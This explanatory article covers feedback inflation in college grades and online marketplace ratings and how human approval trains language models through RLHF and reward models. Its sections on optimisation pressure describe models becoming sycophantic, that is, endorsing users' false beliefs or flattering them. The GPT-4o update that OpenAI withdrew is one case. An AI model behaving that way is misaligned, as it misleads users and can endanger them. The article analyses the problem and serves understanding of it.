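# Feedback inflation and its consequences for models trained on human approval

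## What feedback inflation is and how approval trains a model

Feedback inflation is a rise in ratings over time that exceeds any rise in the quality of what people rate. It occurs in school grades, staff appraisals and the star ratings of online marketplaces. Harvard's undergraduate grades are a well-documented case, in which the top mark no longer distinguishes the best work. Feedback inflation also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on people's approval of the models' answers.

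The Harvard student handbook reserves the grade of A for work of "extraordinary distinction". Yet two-thirds of letter grades at Harvard College are A's, according to a faculty subcommittee's report, *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026). The college's Sophia Freund Prize goes to the summa cum laude (highest honours) graduate with the best grade average of the year. Two students shared it in 2010–11 and 55 in 2024–25, according to terryu's count in *Reaching for the Gorgeous*. Harvard's page on the 2024–25 prizes (2025) credits one winner with "one of the highest grade point averages of her class". The summa cutoff is now so close to the maximum of 4.0 that the college has to calculate averages to five decimal places. The subcommittee thinks such small differences are due more to noise in the grading than to anything the students did.

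High marks may reflect real improvement, such as better students or a marketplace that has lost its worst sellers. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines a large online labour market where employers rate the freelancers they hire. It distinguishes between scores that rise because raters are more satisfied and scores that rise because raters have lowered their standards, and counts only the latter as inflation. The share of contracts with perfect ratings in that market rose from 33% to 85% in six years. To find out how much of the rise was inflation, the economists also used employers' written comments, a measure of satisfaction with less reason to change over time. Employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Comments can grow kinder too, so this comparison probably understates the inflation.

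Feedback inflation occurs when ratings rise over time by more than the quality that raters experience. For a while, the same platform also asked employers privately whether they would hire the freelancer again. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave the same freelancer four stars or more. This gap between opinion and rating shows leniency, but it could stay the same size for decades, and it becomes inflation only if it widens.

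An A at Harvard is meant to mark "extraordinary distinction", which is relative. The subcommittee argues that even if students' work had improved across the board, the bar for distinction would have risen too, and the share of A's should have stayed the same. A five-star rating for a plumber is different, because every plumber in a city could in principle deserve one.

### Three kinds of leniency

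*Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025), a report by the dean of undergraduate education, treats grade compression and grade inflation as separate faults. A's rose from 24% of all Harvard College grades in 2005 to 60.2% in 2025. These figures show that grades are crowded at the top, but someone would have to assess the students' work to tell whether the grades are also inflated.

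Uniform leniency raises every rating by about the same amount. In scale compression, ratings bunch together in a narrow band, usually at the top, so work of different quality gets the same mark. Selective leniency raises ratings only for some kinds of answer, such as those that agree with the rater or flatter them.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that antibiotics will clear up a cold and asks how long to take them. The table shows five possible answers, with marks on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers and marks are all invented.

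| Answer | True quality | Uniform leniency | Scale compression | Selective leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Explains why antibiotics do not work on colds and suggests rest and fluids | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| B. States that antibiotics do not work on colds, and nothing more | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| C. Agrees with the user, but advises asking a doctor first | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| D. Ignores the question and talks about vitamins | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
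| E. Agrees with the user and recommends pills left over from last winter | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 4.8 | 3 |

A uniformly lenient rater adds one mark to every answer's score. This doesn't change the order of the answers or the gaps between their scores, so a reader who knew about the extra mark could subtract it to get the scores the answers deserved.

In the compressed column, the rater has added four marks to every answer, but the scale stops at five. Answers A to D are now tied, and the dangerous answer is only one mark away from them. Uniform leniency becomes compression when marks reach the ceiling, because any further leniency can only create ties. Harvard's faculty told Claybaugh that their own grades worked in much the same way, separating work that met expectations from work that did not but distinguishing very little beyond that.

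The selectively lenient rater adds two and a half marks to any answer that agrees with the user. This moves answer C above A, and the dangerous answer above the merely useless one. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't correct the order, and the average doesn't reveal the problem because it is 3 under both selective and uniform leniency. The type of inflation matters a great deal for training. Uniform leniency may have no effect, compression leaves a model with little to learn from, and selective leniency rewards it for agreeing with the user even when the answer is worse.

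### Ways of collecting approval

In the most familiar method, a rater reads one answer and scores it on a scale. All the kinds of leniency in the table can affect that score.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Even someone who would happily give every answer five stars has to choose, so there is no overall level to inflate. A rater who likes agreement can still favour the answer that agrees with them. Comparisons also omit whether either answer was any good, which marks are at least meant to record, so preferring one answer doesn't mean the rater approved of it.

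Companies with a live product can collect reactions from its users. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains its models partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users click beneath answers, as it explains in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Emoji reactions in a chat channel work in much the same way but offer a few more symbols. A thumb rating is a two-point scale that normally applies to one answer on its own, and it comes only from users who choose to click.

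The rater can also be an AI judge, a language model that grades the output of other models. Developers use AI judges because they are fast and cheap. *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on machine translation, counts feedback from models as part of "reinforcement learning from human feedback".

### From judgements to a reward model

A model in training produces far more answers than people could ever read. Developers therefore build a stand-in for the human raters. A reward model is a model that learns from human judgements to give any answer a numerical score, and developers then use that score to train another model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the whole procedure: it trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard sequence,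 which goes roughly like this:

1. Developers start with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, and have it write alternative answers to many prompts.
2. Human raters compare the answers in pairs and mark which one they prefer.
3. Developers train the reward model on those choices.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

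The reward model in step 3 is usually a language model with a modified output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length guide, describes the usual change, a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. This score has no meaning until the model is trained. Because the raters have supplied only choices, developers need a training rule that connects scores to choices.

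That rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden positive strength. The probability that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of A is exp(rA), where rA is A's score and exp is the exponential function, the rule becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

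If one answer scores 2 and another scores 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the formula predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95.

In training, developers use the formula in reverse. They know which answer the rater chose and look for scores that make that choice probable. For each pair, they compute a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores one point below. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model's weights in small steps to reduce the total penalty over many thousands of pairs. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer A to B, A's score should end up about one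 point above B's.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 12 and 11 predict the same choices as scores of 2 and 1, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method from a statistical point of view, concludes that developers must either set the level by convention or use the scores only for their order and the gaps between them.

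Developers can also train a reward model using ratings on a scale. If the model learns to predict the rating itself, the overall level of the ratings affects its scores. Developers can instead turn the ratings into pairs by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner, but two answers that both received five stars then produce no winner.

### Optimisation pressure and sycophancy

In Step 4, the developers choose how much optimisation pressure to apply, meaning how strongly training or selection moves a model toward high-scoring answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) writes the usual training objective as the model's average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has shifted from another. A larger β therefore reduces the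 penalty and increases the optimisation pressure.

In the idealised solution to this problem, the probability of each answer is its original probability multiplied by exp(β × reward), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward model scores one of them one point higher. The trained model gives the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time with β at 1 and about 95% of the time with β at 3, even though people's opinions of the two answers haven't changed.

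Developers can also apply pressure without further training, through best-of-N selection. The model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If the model writes a certain kind of answer one time in ten, and the reward model scores that kind above all others, the user will receive it about 65% of the time when N is 10. Neither further training nor best-of-N selection checks the reward model's scores against the truth.

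Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Answers C and E in the table are sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues give further examples, such as confirming a mistaken calculation and accepting a flawed premise. They measure sycophancy by how often a model endorses a false belief that the prompt states or implies. Errors a model makes when the user has shown no opinion are ordinary mistakes and do not count toward the measure.

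Other writers use "sycophancy" more broadly, to include empty praise and emotional validation where no fact is in dispute. OpenAI used it this way when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The broader sense is closer to what users complain about, but it is harder to measure because there is often no correct answer to compare the model's response with.

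### Kinds of evidence

The evidence comes from fields whose researchers seldom cite one another. Long-run records from marketplaces, schools and employers can show ratings rising over many years, but researchers can separate inflation from better work only where someone kept a second measure of quality. Economists can model how raters' incentives would make ratings drift and how much information a lenient rating destroys, but theory cannot establish that actual raters have those incentives. In experiments where people reward a learning machine, researchers can vary one thing at a time and measure its effect on the learner, but the tasks are small and the sessions too short to reveal a drift over years. Mathematical and computational analysis of training can trace a given bias from raters' choices through the reward model to the trained model's behaviour, but it cannot show how common that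 bias is among raters. Live deployments show what happened to products with very large numbers of users, but a company usually changes several things at once and publishes little of the data, so outsiders can rarely attribute the result to a single cause.

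## Ratings on online marketplaces over time

The online labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied matches employers with freelancers who do remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer can write a comment and score the freelancer from 1 to 5 on six aspects of the job. The platform combines the scores into one star rating, with skills and quality of work counting for 20% each, and availability, keeping to schedule, communication and cooperation for 15% each. A freelancer's profile shows the average rating over all past jobs, with better-paid jobs counting for more, and displays the average for the last six months more prominently. Ratings are optional, but about 82% of employers have left one.

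The platform also prevents freelancers from answering a bad rating with one of their own. Employers and freelancers have 14 days after the contract ends to rate each other, and neither sees the other's rating until both have submitted one or the time has run out.

The average monthly rating rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. Almost half of that rise came in 2007, when the average went up by about 0.53 stars. Most of the increase came from growth in the share of perfect ratings. The economists' introduction puts the growth in that share at six years, but the underlying data run from 2007 to 2016. Employers regularly gave three stars or less in the early days but almost never did by the end of the period.

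An average rating can rise just because the mix of people or jobs has changed. For instance, employers might have kept rehiring freelancers they already liked. To check this, the economists looked separately at first and repeat contracts between an employer and a freelancer, newcomers and experienced users on both sides, jobs under $100 and over $1,000, and the two most common types of task. Ratings rose similarly in every group. These checks rule out the simplest explanations, but freelancers of every sort may still have been getting better.

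Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces: a rival labour market, a home-sharing platform, a rental market for a durable good, and a service that assigns a nearby provider to each customer. These increases were much smaller, and the charts for all four cover only two or three tenths of a star. Filippas and colleagues had no second measure of satisfaction for these markets, so some or all of the increase could be real improvement. They state in the article's published abstract that they estimated inflation in only one marketplace, where they had detailed records of individual contracts.

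### Separating inflation from satisfaction

To estimate how much of the rise was inflation, the economists compared star ratings with a second measure of satisfaction in an early period. They then used that relationship to predict the ratings later employers would have given if standards had stayed the same.

Suppose that employers who wrote a certain kind of comment in the early period gave four stars on average, and that employers who write the same kind of comment years later give 4.6. The extra 0.6 stars is inflation. If comments have become warmer in the meantime, the predicted rating rises too, and that part of the increase counts as real improvement. Over all contracts in the later period,

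inflation = average actual rating − average rating predicted from the second measure.

The economists used written comments as a second measure because the platform had them for its whole history. A critical comment also harms a freelancer less than a low score does, because the platform doesn't average comments and employers comparing candidates see the stars first. The economists trained a program on 1,492 early reviews to predict the star rating from the comment's words and short phrases, then applied it to all the later reviews.

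The average quarterly star rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86, while the rating predicted from the comments rose only to 4.25. Warmer comments therefore account for 0.29 stars of the 0.90-star increase and leave 0.61 unexplained, which the economists put at 67.7% of the total. When they instead trained the program on 10,555 reviews from a later period, the estimate fell to 56.6%. Their 2020 draft gives the share as more than 50%, while the abstract of the version that *Marketing Science* published in 2022 attributes "much of" the increase to inflation, without a percentage. The two estimates suggest that inflation accounts for between half and two-thirds of the increase.

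The economists regard their figures as lower bounds, because comments can inflate as well. One employer described a freelancer's work as "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". But the figures could also be too high. A short comment is only a rough guide to satisfaction, and a program trained on rough evidence predicts ratings close to the average in its training data. If employers really had become much happier, the predicted rating would have risen by less than their satisfaction did, and the method would have counted the difference as inflation. The economists rule out this error by assuming that each level of satisfaction has its own distinct level of comment.

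The comparison of ratings for "terrible" work in 2008 and 2015 comes from a simpler test that doesn't use the program. The economists took eight short sentences that employers often used, four favourable and four unfavourable, and found that the ratings given with all eight rose. Ratings given with favourable sentences such as "good job" were already high and had little room to rise. Employers who wrote "good job" might also have been happier with the work in one year than in another, but it is much harder to see how "terrible" could have come to describe work that was a whole star better.

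The economists also considered whether strict raters had left the platform while generous ones stayed. They measured how generously each employer active in early 2009 had rated, relative to the comments that employer wrote. Those who stayed longer had not been noticeably more generous than the rest.

### Public and private ratings

The platform also asked employers whether they would rehire the freelancer, and promised not to show their answers to freelancers or other employers. About 15% answered "definitely not" or "probably not", while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or fewer.

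Just over a quarter of the employers who privately said they would "definitely not" rehire a freelancer still gave at least four stars in public, as did about 69% of those who answered "probably not". Across both groups, the share was about half. Employers hardly ever gave a public rating that was worse than their private opinion. Among those who would definitely rehire, almost 96% gave a rating in the top quarter-star of the scale.

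The gap between private and public ratings also grew. In June 2014 the platform replaced its question with one that asked employers how likely they were to recommend the freelancer, on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months the average private rating fell while the average public rating rose slightly. Relative to their starting levels, the two were 3.5 percentage points apart by the end.

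The divergence is modest and covers only nine months. But the same employers gave both ratings for the same jobs, so a change in the mix of employers or jobs can't explain it. The economists also found no jump in public ratings when the private question first appeared. A jump would be expected if employers had begun to complain privately instead of publicly, which would separate the two ratings without any change in standards.

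### Guilt and retaliation

When employers give a freelancer a bad rating, some of the harm comes back to them as guilt, complaints or retaliation. The economists call this a reflected cost. Freelancers on this platform can't give a bad rating in return, but they can still argue, criticise the employer elsewhere or refuse further work.

A fixed reflected cost would make ratings generous but would not make them rise year after year. The economists argue, and set out in a formal model, that ratings rise because the harm done by any given rating depends on what everyone else receives. Four stars is a good rating in a market where the average is 3.7. Once most freelancers have five, a freelancer with four looks worse than the competition and may lose work. An employer who wants to do no more harm than before has to give a higher rating, and each employer who does so makes four stars look a little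 worse.

In March 2015 the platform announced that it would use the private ratings to calculate a new score for each freelancer and show it on their profile. This change let the economists test part of this account. The score changed only after five new ratings had come in, so freelancers generally couldn't tell which employer had given which rating. Employers who feared only retaliation therefore had no new reason to be generous. But a low private rating could now lead to a freelancer losing work, which gave employers who felt guilty about that a reason to rate more generously.

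Private ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Across almost 900,000 contracts, the gap between the actual private rating and the one predicted from the comment widened by 0.133 points. When the economists left out the heaviest users and compared each employer's ratings before and after the change, the gap widened by 0.138 points. In their preferred analysis, private ratings rose relative to the comments by 0.067 points at once and by a further 0.011 points each month.

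The effect of 0.133 points is small, equivalent to about a twentieth of a star on a scale from one to five stars, while public ratings on the same platform rose by more than a full star in nine years. Even with the monthly increase, the gap would have grown by only about 0.2 points after a year. Private ratings already averaged more than nine out of ten, so they had little room to rise. Still, the result is much stronger evidence that concern for freelancers can raise ratings than that it caused most of the long rise in public ratings.

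The result also separates guilt from pressure less cleanly than the design suggests. The economists note that freelancers may have told employers about the new score. Employers might then have given higher ratings because the freelancer was pressing them, or because they had only just learned how much a low rating could hurt. Some employers may also have doubted that a batch of five would hide them. And the platform made the change for everyone at once, so no employers remained under the old rules for comparison. In the 2020 draft, the economists nonetheless claim to have identified the root cause of inflation. In the published abstract, they say only that they "consider the likely causes".

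Raters may also pick up generous habits from the people around them. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, an exploratory study of reviewers in one platform community, divides their careers into newcomer, inflator and veteran phases, and finds that newcomers are less likely to inflate their ratings. On the labour market, however, first-time employers also became more generous as the years went by. They can't have learned this from rating freelancers there themselves, but they could see the ratings that other employers had left.

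### What buyers lose

Filippas and colleagues measured how much of the variation in ratings depended on which freelancer had done the work, to find out whether employers had lost information as ratings bunched at five stars.

A freelancer's rating is a useful guide to their next job if ratings differ consistently between freelancers, for example if one regularly gets 4.8 and another regularly gets 3.5. A single rating is much less informative if each freelancer's ratings vary as much as ratings across all freelancers. For each quarter, the economists took freelancers with at least two jobs and calculated the share of the variation in ratings that differences between freelancers could not explain. This share rose from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016, so by the end most of the variation came from something other than the freelancer, such as the particular job or the employer's mood.

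The calculation assumes that freelancers' abilities varied as much in 2016 as in 2007. If the weakest had left the platform, the remaining freelancers would have been more alike, and the unexplained share would have risen even if every rater had been honest. Ratings would then have been less informative, but employers would also have needed them less. INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), a summary by the journal's publisher, describes rating systems in general as "becoming less useful over time", but the economists measured the loss of information in this labour market, not in the other four.

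The effect of rating inflation on buyers is hard to isolate when the quality of what they buy may also be changing. *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms*, by Aziz, Li and Telang, avoids this problem by studying a platform that changed its rule for displaying ratings. The new rule raised the displayed ratings of all restaurants, so the increase did not come from better food or more lenient customers. Sales rose, according to *Inflation of online ratings can be beneficial and detrimental* (2022), a summary of the research, but users explored restaurants less, and sales became concentrated among the popular ones. Buyers who can no longer tell sellers apart by their ratings may well rely on popularity instead, which would make it harder for a good but little-known restaurant to find customers.

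### eBay, Airbnb and Uber

On the auction site eBay, half of all sellers have only positive ratings, and a seller at the tenth percentile has 98.21% positive ratings. These figures come from the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, whose work Filippas and colleagues cite. Nosko and Tadelis also found that dissatisfied buyers often leave no rating, so a missing rating can be a sign of a bad experience. Suppose two sellers have each completed 100 sales and received only positive ratings, but one has 80 ratings and the other has 50. Both have a score of 100%, but the second seller has probably disappointed more buyers. The platform can detect this difference because it has each seller's sales count, which buyers lack if they are shown only the percentage.

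Retaliatory ratings were a serious problem on eBay. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2010) used eBay data and laboratory experiments to show that reputations are distorted when each side's rating responds to the other's. It also found that changing how feedback passes between the two sides makes reputations more accurate and increases trust. According to other research that Filippas and colleagues discuss, eBay's ratings became more informative and its buyers more satisfied when it stopped sellers from giving negative ratings to buyers who had complained about them.

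The home-rental platform Airbnb also tried to remove the fear of getting a bad review in return, by revealing guests' and hosts' reviews simultaneously. Andrey Fradkin, Elena Grewal and David Holtz found that this change reduced the percentage of five-star ratings by only 1.2%. If this fear had been the main reason for guests' generosity, the drop should have been much larger. Ratings on the labour market also inflated, even though they were hidden from the start. Preventing retaliation seems to make reviewers more honest without lowering their ratings much.

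Uber passengers rarely meet the same driver again, so they have little reason to fear retaliation. Even so, nearly 90% of trips on UberX, the company's standard service, in Chicago in early 2017 received five stars, according to figures from the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, cited by Filippas and colleagues. According to Quartz, Uber also decided to require riders to explain any rating below five stars. An explanation could help the driver improve, but such a rule also makes five stars the quickest rating to give, even for a passenger who thought the ride was merely fine.

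### Ratings of products

If people inflate ratings out of concern for the person being rated, who might lose work over a bad review, they should inflate product ratings less. Research on product reviews seems to fit this. David Godes and José Silva found that the average Amazon review became more negative over time, and Xinxin Li and Lorin Hitt also found reasons for ratings to decline.

But both pairs of researchers explain the falling averages without reflected cost. Li and Hitt found that the people who value a product most tend to buy it first, so later reviews come from less enthusiastic customers. Godes and Silva suggest that earlier reviews become less useful to later buyers for predicting what they will like. Either process could lower averages even if reviewers were becoming more lenient, so falling averages don't prove that product ratings are free of inflation. Some product ratings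 also rise. On one wine-review platform, average scores rose by about 4% between 2014 and 2020, while the ratings predicted from the written reviews hardly changed. Wine can't complain or retaliate against a reviewer, so something other than reflected cost must also be able to raise ratings.

Hotel reviews fall somewhere between reviews of people and reviews of products, because a manager can reply in public. Davide Proserpio and Georgios Zervas found that hotels that began replying to reviews then received fewer but longer negative ones. They think dissatisfied guests hesitate to leave a short complaint they can't defend if they expect the hotel to examine it. Judith Chevalier, Yaniv Dover and Dina Mayzlin argue that replies encourage negative reviews, because guests can see that someone is paying attention. The two accounts differ on the direction of the effect, but in both, reviewers adjust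 what they write to the response they expect.

### Redesigning the scale

A platform can try to change what the levels of its rating scale mean. *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms* (Garg and Johari, 2018) analyses a randomised trial of different rating scales on an online labour market. Some of the scales used words, and most of their levels were positive. An invented example is "poor", "acceptable", "good", "excellent" and "the best I have ever hired". Ratings on these scales were less inflated and more informative than usual.

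Wording like this probably helps in two ways. A scale with several positive levels lets employers distinguish excellent freelancers from good ones without criticizing either. On an ordinary five-star scale, once four stars looks like criticism, only one level is left for everything from satisfactory to superb. The words also make exaggeration more obvious. Five stars can mean "no complaints", but an employer who calls three competent web designers in a row "the best I have ever hired" knows that this is an exaggeration.

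Garg and Johari also looked at how much each level should count in a freelancer's score. Platforms usually treat the steps between stars as equal, although the step from four to five may separate freelancers far better than the step from one to two, levels that few raters use. A platform could instead give the levels whatever values best distinguish good freelancers from mediocre ones. This would not separate freelancers who had all received the same top rating, so the scale still needs wording that gets raters to use more than one level.

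A trial can show how people respond to a new scale, but their standards may slip again once they are used to it. Filippas and colleagues expect that a higher maximum or additional categories would give only temporary relief. Private ratings on the labour market they studied support this view, since those ratings began to rise as soon as they could affect a freelancer's prospects. A verbal scale would face the same pressure if employers used it to decide whom to hire, and the comments on that platform suggest that words can inflate too. To find out whether a new scale keeps working, a platform would need to use it for years and compare it with a second measure of satisfaction.

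Using fewer rating levels, such as a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down instead of five stars, would avoid disagreement about whether four stars is a negative rating. But raters could no longer distinguish good work from excellent work. eBay already summarises its sellers by their share of positive ratings, and half of them have a perfect score.

Platforms can also try to reward honesty. The review site Yelp awards badges to its top reviewers and lets anyone see how each reviewer's ratings are distributed, so a person who gives everyone five stars is easy to spot. Paying people to leave feedback might bring in some dissatisfied customers who now stay silent, though it could be expensive. Some institutions limit how many top marks a rater may give, but this is difficult in a marketplace, where buyers rate sellers one at a time rather than ranking a group.

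## Grades and staff appraisals over time

A teacher grades a whole class at once, so a university can limit the number of top marks in a way that a marketplace can't. Several American colleges have tried this after decades of rising grades. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points and a B is worth 3, the average grade at US colleges rose from about 2.4 in 1960 to about 3.0 in 2006. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) cites these figures from Stuart Rojstaczer and Christopher Healy, who found little change between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. Most of the rise therefore came before and after that period.

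At Harvard, A's made up 40.3% of grades in 2015, about midway between their shares in 2005 and 2025. According to Claybaugh, grades in most courses rose slowly in the early 2010s and faster later in the decade, jumped during the year of remote teaching, and then levelled off. The median graduate's grade average rose from 3.56 to 3.83 in 15 years, according to *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, an article from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

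### Better students or lower standards

Grades might have risen because students improved. Many critics of high grades assume that students didn't, which is one of the complaints in *Princeton likely to rescind grade deflation policy* (2014), a blog post from CITP, a research centre at Princeton.

Denning, Eide and colleagues looked for signs that students had improved in *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* (2022). American 17-year-olds have scored about the same on national reading and maths tests since the 1970s, while a growing share of them have gone to college. The average new student should therefore have become slightly less prepared. The economists also examined the records of 411,951 students at nine large public universities, where average first-year grades rose by 0.019 points a year between 1990 and 2000. Among students with the same admissions test scores, home area,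 major and first-semester courses, the rise was still 0.014 points a year.

Admissions tests can't show whether students learned more after they arrived, so the economists turned to a public liberal arts college where all first-year students take a required set of courses with common final exams. The college's average grade rose from 2.77 to 3.02 over about a decade, according to Education Next (2022). In each of two required science courses, 9 of the 12 finals between 2001 and 2012 were identical to another year's. Among students with the same score on the same exam, course grades rose by 0.06 points with each later year of entry, which over ten years would raise a B to nearly an A-minus.

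The exam serves the same purpose here as employers' comments did in the labour market, and it is also an imperfect measure. It counted for at most about a quarter of the course grade, so later students may have done better on the rest of the work. With exam scores held fixed, grades rose by 0.021 points a year across all first-year courses at the college, about a third of the rise in the two science courses. Still, the results make it hard to explain the college's higher grades by better learning alone.

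Harvard has no comparable exam, and its students report working more, with 6.30 hours a week outside class for each course in spring 2025, up from 5.55 in spring 2015. But in October 2025 Claybaugh published her report urging colleagues to grade more strictly, and the share of A's that term was 53.4%, down from 60.2% in the previous academic year, according to an email of hers that Fox News quotes from the student newspaper. One autumn term is not strictly comparable with a full year. Even so, grades fell much faster than students could have changed, which suggests that many of the A's depended on how lenient teachers chose to be.

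### Pressures on graders

About half of the Harvard faculty who answered Claybaugh's survey said they could not give students the grades they had earned, and the rest said they could, but only with difficulty. Claybaugh surveyed faculty with particular teaching duties, such as directors of undergraduate studies and teachers of large introductory courses, so their answers may not represent the whole faculty.

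Achen and Courant (2009), in *What Are Grades Made Of?*, describe how such a situation could arise. Grading slightly more softly than students expect pleases the class and does the teacher no harm. Once some teachers do it, the others have to follow or become known as harsh. The same logic applied in the labour market, where a four-star rating hurt a freelancer more as other freelancers' ratings rose. Achen and Courant admit that their account is hard to verify or refute, partly because grades have been rising steadily for so long.

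Departments may use grades to compete for students. If so, departments with compulsory courses should grade more strictly than those whose students could easily go elsewhere. In records from 25 departments at the University of Michigan between 1992 and 2008, all the low-grading departments, such as maths, physics and economics, taught large required courses. Astronomy and geology, which are also quantitative, graded more generously at the introductory level. Many of their students only needed to take some science course and could choose which.

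Freshman composition doesn't fit, because nearly everyone has to take it and its average grade was a B+. Achen and Courant have another explanation that might apply. Students can argue about an essay mark far more easily than about a wrong answer in maths, so a low mark causes the teacher more trouble. This probably does matter, but the two explanations predict opposite things for a required writing course, so together they could account for either strict or lenient grading. They also explain differences between departments better than they explain a general rise, which at Michigan was so slow that a B would have taken about 30 years to become a B+.

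Teachers also worry about what students will write about them. Harvard made course evaluations compulsory in 2008, and Claybaugh reports that junior staff fear losing out on jobs or tenure because of low scores. Yet an analysis by two Harvard researchers found that grades barely predicted a teacher's scores, and that workload didn't predict them at all. But grades may vary too little to predict much when most students in most courses get A's.

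Wellesley College provides better evidence, because a 2004 rule forced some departments to lower their grades and left others alone. Butcher and colleagues found that students' ratings of professors in the affected departments then fell by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, relative to ratings in the other departments. The share of students who strongly recommended their professor fell by about 5 percentage points, from 61%. Some students may have been annoyed by the rule itself, but professors' fear of being punished for strict grading seems to have some basis, even if the punishment is mild.

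High grades and high evaluations could both be signs of good teaching. The Wellesley economists cite a study that makes this less likely. Michela Braga, Marco Paccagnella and Michele Pellizzari looked at courses to which a university had randomly assigned students, and found that students who rated their professors more highly tended to do worse in later courses.

Philip Babcock, an economist who studies how students use their time, blames professor evaluations for much of the long-run rise in grades. He told Maclean's that study time fell most between 1961 and 1981, when these evaluations became popular and gave teachers a reason to grade more easily. The timing fits the rise in grades during the 1960s but fits less well with the 1970s and 1980s, when grades hardly moved.

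Some of the leniency at Harvard was unrelated to teachers' own interests. For about a decade, the college reminded faculty that many students were under stress or had arrived poorly prepared, and many teachers responded by relaxing their requirements. Others replaced exams with frequent small assignments, which reward effort more than mastery. A few gave an A to anyone who completed all the work.

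### Effects on students

Babcock (2010), in *Real Costs of Nominal Grade Inflation?*, used 12 quarters of course evaluations from the University of California, San Diego, to test whether students work less when they expect high grades. He compared offerings of the same course taught by the same instructor. By his estimate, students would study about 50% less in a class where the average expected grade was an A than in one where it was a C. The expectations of the rest of the class seemed to matter more than the student's own, so students were probably responding to how strictly the class was graded.

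Babcock thinks his estimate is too low because students who study hard also have reason to expect better grades, which would hide part of the effect. The estimate could also be too high if the material was harder in some quarters, since students would then have studied more and expected lower grades without any change in the instructor's standards. Reported study time at Harvard rose along with grades, so other influences can outweigh this effect.

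Grading also seems to affect students long after they leave the class. In *Easy A's, Less Pay*, Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) studied high school students in Los Angeles and Maryland, and followed those in Maryland into college and work. Grades had risen in both places. In Los Angeles, they rose by 0.23 points between 2004 and 2013 even among students with near-average test scores.

To measure each teacher's leniency, the economists predicted each student's grade from that year's state test score, earlier grades and scores, and other school records. A lenient teacher gives grades that are consistently higher than predicted. The economists estimated each year's leniency from the teacher's other years, so that an unusually good class could not affect both the measure and the results. They separately measured how readily each teacher passed students who would otherwise have failed.

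They then compared students whose maths and English teachers differed in general leniency by one standard deviation, a typical amount. In Los Angeles, students with the more lenient teachers scored about 0.02 standard deviations lower on the next year's tests. In Maryland, students with the more lenient teachers were 0.6 percentage points less likely to be in college a year after they were due to finish school, and earned $56 to $145 less a year over the first six years.

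The economists estimate that each year a lenient teacher works reduces students' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872, or roughly $2,300 for each of about 92 students. They assume that the percentage loss from the first six years lasts for the students' entire careers.

Leniency towards students on the verge of failing had different effects. It made them less likely to repeat a year, by 1.2 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.4 in Maryland, and slightly more likely to finish high school. It didn't measurably lower their later test scores, but fewer of them earned bachelor's degrees. A student who gets a D instead of an F can continue with the next course, whereas one who gets an A for B-level work has less reason to study.

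The main doubt about these results is whether lenient grading caused the losses. Schools didn't assign teachers at random, and lenient teachers also tended to be worse at raising test scores. Denning and colleagues adjusted for teaching quality, but no such adjustment is perfect. They also compared lenient teachers with strict ones, so their results may not apply when all grades rise together over time. In that case, colleges and employers can learn to expect more of an applicant with the same average.

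Higher grades seem to have helped more people finish college. In national surveys, 48.7% of college entrants from the high school class of 1992 graduated from college, compared with 52.5% from the class of 2004. In the 2022 study on completion rates, a statistical decomposition attributed 95% of the increase to higher first-year grades. This doesn't prove that grades caused the increase, but it is plausible because many colleges dismiss students whose average falls below about 2.0.

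### Attempts to lower grades

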